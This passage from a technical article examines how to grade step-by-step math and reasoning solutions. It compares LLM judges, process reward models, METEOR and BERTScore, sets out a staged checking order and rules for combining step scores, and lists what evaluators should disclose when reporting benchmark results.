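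Not every judge errs in this direction. Sun and colleagues tested judges on flawed solutions in science and logic, counting how often they missed the first error and how often they objected to an earlier, valid step. The four best process reward models missed 53 percent of the errors and objected too early in 23 percent of cases. The four best prompted models missed 27 percent and objected too early in 29 percent. GPT-5.5 objected too early in 42 percent of cases. The prompted models were worst at spotting miscalculations. With extended thinking turned off, GPT-5.5 missed 43 percent of them. A program that recalculates the arithmetic would catch many of these.

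A judge can also anchor on the reference or marking scheme and reward solutions for resembling it. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs that their best judge had misgraded. The judge had given credit to proofs that mirrored the marking scheme's structure even when their central claims were false, the same mistake METEOR makes with B. It had also marked down proofs for early missteps although the rest was correct. The best test for anchoring would be to give a judge the same correct solution twice, once with a reference that takes the same route and once with one that takes a different route, and see whether the verdict changes.

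Without a reference, the judge has to solve the problem as well as grade the solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions with known grades. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalizes a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference. Two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 without the reference and marking scheme, and no model reached 0.70 with them. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference and made things up.

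These proofs are altered copies of the reference, so they test whether a judge detects errors in similar text, but not whether it accepts a method different from the reference's.

Across the models studied by Srivatsa and colleagues, solving a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution to it. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 87 percent of the PRM800K problems, more than any other model in the study, but located only 22 percent of the errors without help.

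Finally, the same judge can give the same solution different grades on different runs. Taking the median of five o3 runs lowered the average error from 0.98 to 0.93 points. Ospanov and colleagues had judges vote 16 times, which raised agreement with the experts by about 5 percent over a single run. Voting reduces random variation but barely changes a consistent bias. Kimi-K2.5 overrated the proofs by 2.24 points in a single run and by 2.15 after 16 votes.

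To reduce this bias, Ospanov and colleagues had the judge write an argument for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair the arguments were, focusing on grades that looked promising or had few ratings so far. Kimi's bias fell to 0.20, but its agreement with the experts was still only 0.35.

### Do judges replace METEOR and BERTScore?

Unlike either overlap metric, an LLM judge can check whether a solution is right by comparing each step with its premises. This lets it reject B's addition and D's second sentence. It can also accept C without a reference that counts in boxes. In the Greek examination study, the judge separated strong models from weak ones far more clearly than BERTScore did. But the results on planted errors show how often a judge fails to make distinctions it is capable of making, so it needs a perturbation test as much as METEOR does.

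A judge's grades are also much harder to reproduce. The same METEOR program gives the same score every time, but a judge's grade depends on the model, the prompt, the material provided and the run, and a company may withdraw the model. Small changes in setup can look like progress. Suppose a team graded last year's proofs with o3 and a marking scheme, and this year's with o3, the same scheme and a reference solution. The bias would move from −0.38 to −0.01, so the average grade would rise by about 0.37 points even if the proofs were no better.

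Judging also takes more compute. SPARE used about 4,600 tokens per solution on MATH. At that rate, labeling a set the size of *ProcessBench* would take almost 16 million tokens for one run and almost 80 million for five, while METEOR could score the same set on a laptop.

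## Combining the checks into a score and reporting it

It makes sense to run programs first and use the judge only for what they can't settle, because programs are cheaper to run and their results are easier to reproduce. Nwadike and colleagues recommend the same order because they consider a mechanical check stronger evidence than a judge's verdict.

### A working order

| Stage | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
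|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the reference | Errors in its printed arithmetic | A wrong formula, an ambiguous question |
| 2. Compare the final answers | A wrong answer | Whether valid steps led to a right one |
| 3. Match the milestones | How much of the reference's route the solution states | Whether the solution needed a missing value |
| 4. Recompute displayed arithmetic | A false equation | Whether it was the right calculation to do |
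| 5. Ask a judge | A wrong operation or inference | Errors that the judge overlooks or invents |
| 6. Have people read a sample | Roughly how often the other stages fail | Individual solutions outside the sample |

An easy way to begin the first stage is to grade the reference solution as if it were a candidate. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists reference solutions that fail their own grader as a common cause of misleading scores. It also advises suspecting the task or the grader when a model makes many attempts and fails them all.

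For the pencil solutions, the second stage rejects A and B. The third stage marks C and D for closer reading because both lack the 60, but it doesn't reject them. The fourth stage rejects D if D includes its equations. Otherwise, D goes to the judge along with C. The judge reads at most two of the four solutions, unless the grader also wants to know where A and B went wrong.

A solution can pass the first four stages and still misstate a rule, as the engineering solutions with altered formulas did. A few such cases have little effect on a ranking of models. If the solutions will be used for training or teaching, the judge should read every one that has a right answer.

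The solutions left for the judge are harder to grade than average, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on them. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) had models mark handwritten physics solutions. Several models gave almost the same marks as humans on perfect solutions, but all the models made much larger errors on flawed ones.

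Three precautions help at this stage. Donaldson and colleagues first gave the judge three solutions in one prompt, then switched to one at a time because the first solution could influence the marks for the others. El Filali and Bedar suggest letting the judge answer "Unknown", and a person can then read those cases. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, proposes having the judge decide on individual criteria and a program calculate the total.

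The sample for human review should include solutions that the earlier stages accepted, because errors in those will otherwise go unnoticed. If people read 100 randomly chosen accepted solutions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be 3 percent. At that rate, the chance of drawing 100 solutions without errors is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

### From step results to one score

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the fourth contains a fatal error, and the later steps follow correctly from the wrong result. For now, those later steps count as valid.

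| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the steps | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0 |
| Share of steps before the first error | 3/10 = 0.3 |

The error lowers the mean only slightly, much as a wrong number only slightly lowers a METEOR score. If the score is the minimum, the solution fails. Scoring by the position of the first error shows how far the solution got, which is useful to a tutor, but an error in the last step would still leave a score of 0.9.

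Nwadike and colleagues recommend two figures for a whole benchmark. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps per solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is valid. The two can differ widely. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled the steps of model-written solutions to olympiad problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

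Taking the minimum step score means that one false alarm fails a sound solution. If a judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid steps and its errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution passes 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰) and a thirty-step one only 55 percent. Rechecking any solution with only one rejected step would reduce this problem.

Process reward models give each step a score between 0 and 1, which allows more ways to combine the scores. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the mean is 0.87, the minimum is 0.10 and the product is 0.06. The product also penalizes length, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and thirty give 0.21. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean to choose among eight solutions to problems with images. The geometric mean removes the effect of length, but it still gives the example above 0.76 despite the bad step.

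The best rule also depends on what the step scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) considers the product or minimum reasonable when each score is the probability that a step is correct. Models trained on repeated continuations estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. For these models, the last step's score worked better than the product or minimum because it reflects the whole solution. The product and minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or LLM judges.

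### Should A lose marks twice?

Graders disagree about how to mark A's second step, which correctly subtracts 18 from the wrong 50.

The mathematics mark schemes of AQA (2024), an English examination board, give "follow through" marks for correct working after an earlier mistake. A's second step would earn one. Pandit and colleagues count every step derived from a mistake as wrong, because a competition proof must be correct throughout to get full points. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, a later step that only restates an earlier error can still count as correct, but one that uses the error to reach a conclusion is wrong. A's second step would be wrong under this rule, with the multiplication recorded as the cause. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first error, so it needs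 no rule for later steps.

A third label preserves more information. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, distinguish native errors, where the step itself is faulty, from accumulation errors, where a valid step rests on a faulty one. A has one of each, and D has two native errors. A language model identifies which earlier steps each step depends on, then checks the step's calculation on its own and its logic against those premises. A program follows these dependencies to find valid steps that rest on wrong ones. Checking steps against only their premises improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

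The choice of convention has a large effect on the mean. In the ten-step example, if all six later steps depend on the error, marking them wrong lowers the mean from 0.9 to 0.3 but doesn't change the minimum or the position of the first error. When the purpose is to diagnose mistakes, A's second step should count as valid because A contains only one mistake, though A as a whole should still fail.

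Follow-through credit can be too generous if the first mistake undermines the rest of the solution. In one of Donaldson and colleagues' examples, a student used 0.16 m for the distance between two plates instead of 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor slip and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, judging that it invalidated the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another person might have marked it differently. *SoK* recommends judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, but defining the most serious errors in advance. A grader could use such a list to decide when to stop giving follow-through credit.

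### The four solutions under all the checks

In this table, A's second step counts as valid.

| Candidate | METEOR | Final answer | Milestones reached | Valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.861 | Wrong | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 0.932 | Wrong | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| C | 0.248 | Right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| D | 0.932 | Right | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The best rule is to accept a solution only if its final answer is right and every step is valid. C passes, and the other three fail. A rule that checked only the steps would accept a solution that stopped after "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils." Donaldson and colleagues' human markers followed a similar rule, giving full credit for valid alternative methods and no credit for a correct value that came from flawed steps.

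If the rejected solutions also need to be ranked, the share of valid steps ties A and B and puts D last. This is reasonable because D contains two errors and reaches the right answer by luck. Milestones can show how far a wrong solution got, but they shouldn't lower C's score.

Averaging the checks is less reliable than requiring both conditions. With equal weights for the final answer, milestones and valid steps, C scores 0.83, D 0.50, B 0.33 and A 0.17. D beats A and B because its lucky correct answer offsets its invalid steps. Adding METEOR as a fourth, equally weighted component lowers C to 0.69 and raises D to 0.61. At a METEOR weight of one third, D overtakes C.

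### Two benchmarks that give BERTScore a share

Some evaluations published in 2026 still include BERTScore in their totals. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the ClinicalSkillQA 2026 Shared Task*, describe a competition with 200 sets of shuffled frames from videos of emergency procedures. A system has to put the frames in order and explain the order. The score out of 100 is

56 × exact order + 24 × pair order + 20 × BERTScore

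Exact order is the share of sets in which every frame is in the right place. Pair order is the share of neighboring frame pairs that appear in the right relative order. The organizers chose BERTScore for the explanations because different wording can describe the same clinical action. They acknowledge that BERTScore may not fully reflect clinical correctness or whether an explanation fits the images.

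A 20 percent weight can have much less influence than it suggests. If BERTScores differ by only 0.04 between the best and worst systems, the effect on the total is

100 × 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.8 points

The BERTScores of the four models tested on the Greek mathematics examinations differed by exactly this amount, while the judge's scores differed by 74 points. At the same weight, the judge's scores would have changed the total by almost 15 points.

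In ClinicalSkillQA, the spread was wider.

| Team | Exact order | Pair order | BERTScore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZZUNLP | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 71.43 |
| qqpprun | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 63.88 |
| DLNLP | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 30.44 |
| zhekun | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 28.71 |

The last-placed team, zhekun, ordered only 3 percent of the sets correctly, yet it got 14.8 points from BERTScore, more than half its total. BERTScore also accounts for about 4.8 of the 7.6 points between first and second place. The ranking of all seven teams would have been the same without it.

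Gemini 3 Pro drafted the reference explanations, and GPT-5.2 revised them before two physicians made corrections. A system that writes like these models could therefore also gain points for its style.

The German public-sector benchmark in Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, gives BERTScore a larger share, but only for summaries. The summarization score is the average of four measures, each weighted at 25 percent:

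- BERTScore
- SemScore, which compares one embedding of each whole summary
- factual correctness, which an LLM judge assesses against the reference
- the proportion of summaries written in German

Dalerci and colleagues include BERTScore because a good summary may paraphrase its source. They add the other measures partly because BERTScore can give high scores to related but false content. But SemScore also measures similarity to the reference, and the two correlated at 0.81 across the 39 models. Half of the total score therefore comes from two similar measures.

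They also found that BERTScore penalizes long outputs. Its correlation with output length relative to the reference was ρ = −0.37, while the correlation for factual correctness was about zero. BERTScore's formula explains this better than a difference in quality does, because extra words with no close match in the reference lower precision, and factual correctness did not fall as outputs got longer. Mistral Large 3 ranked first on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked second and 29th. Such gaps affected only 6 of the 39 models, whose summaries were on average more than three times as long as the references.

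Dalerci and colleagues defend the combination by arguing that a summary should follow its instructions as well as contain correct claims, and they suggest measuring instruction-following separately in future. The length penalty is easier to justify for summaries than for mathematics, where it would lower the score of a solution that shows every calculation, even though that solution is easier to check.

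Small differences in BERTScore can change how the best models rank. At a 25 percent weight, a BERTScore difference of 0.04 moves the total by 0.01 on MÖVE's scale from 0 to 1, and the models in second and eighth place are only 0.009 apart.

### What to report

A reader should be able to tell which program produced a score and which choices affected it.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
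| Encoder, layer and software version | Different encoders use different parts of the scale. |
| Whether BERTScore is rescaled | Rescaling widens the gaps between systems. |
| Tokenization and maximum length | The program may drop a minus sign or cut off the answer. |
| Number of references and how the metric combines them | Keeping the best match can only raise a score. |
| Tolerances for answers and steps | At 5 percent, 40 pencils counts as 42. |
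| Judge, version, prompt, materials and number of runs | Each can change the grades. |
| Rules for later steps and for combining steps | The same solution can get 0.9, 0.3 or 0. |
| Results for each kind of error | An average hides what the checks miss. |

Rescaling BERTScore matters more in a weighted total than when the metric is reported alone, because it can change which system wins. With a baseline of 0.831, a raw difference of 0.04 becomes 0.24. At a 20 percent weight, that difference moves a 100-point total by 4.7 points instead of 0.8. The ClinicalSkillQA overview doesn't name the encoder or state whether the organizers rescaled the scores.

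MÖVE names its encoder, a multilingual version of BERT that accepts at most 512 tokens. The reference summaries in one of its datasets average 818 words. Unless Dalerci and colleagues split the texts, the standard software would have cut off the end of many of them.

A report of a judge's accuracy also needs to name the task. On Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, GPT-5 had an F1 of 85.8 for labeling steps, 89.5 for deciding whether a whole solution was correct, and 69.7 for finding the first error. Quoting the whole-solution score to a tutor who needs to find the first error would make the judge look much better at that task than it is.

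Nwadike and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about reasoning. At level 0, an evaluation reports only final answers. At level 1, it also provides the reasoning but doesn't test it. At level 2, it measures whether the steps are valid. Nwadike and colleagues also ask evaluators to report the prompt format, sampling settings, token limit and any tools the model could use. A benchmark that scores reasoning only by BERTScore belongs at level 1.

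Reporting the detection rate for each kind of error lets readers estimate how the checks would perform on their own data. Suppose the checks catch 95 percent of arithmetic errors and 20 percent of wrong inferences. On a test set where four in five errors are arithmetic and the rest are wrong inferences, they catch 80 percent overall. If those proportions are reversed for a stronger model, the same checks catch only 35 percent of its errors.
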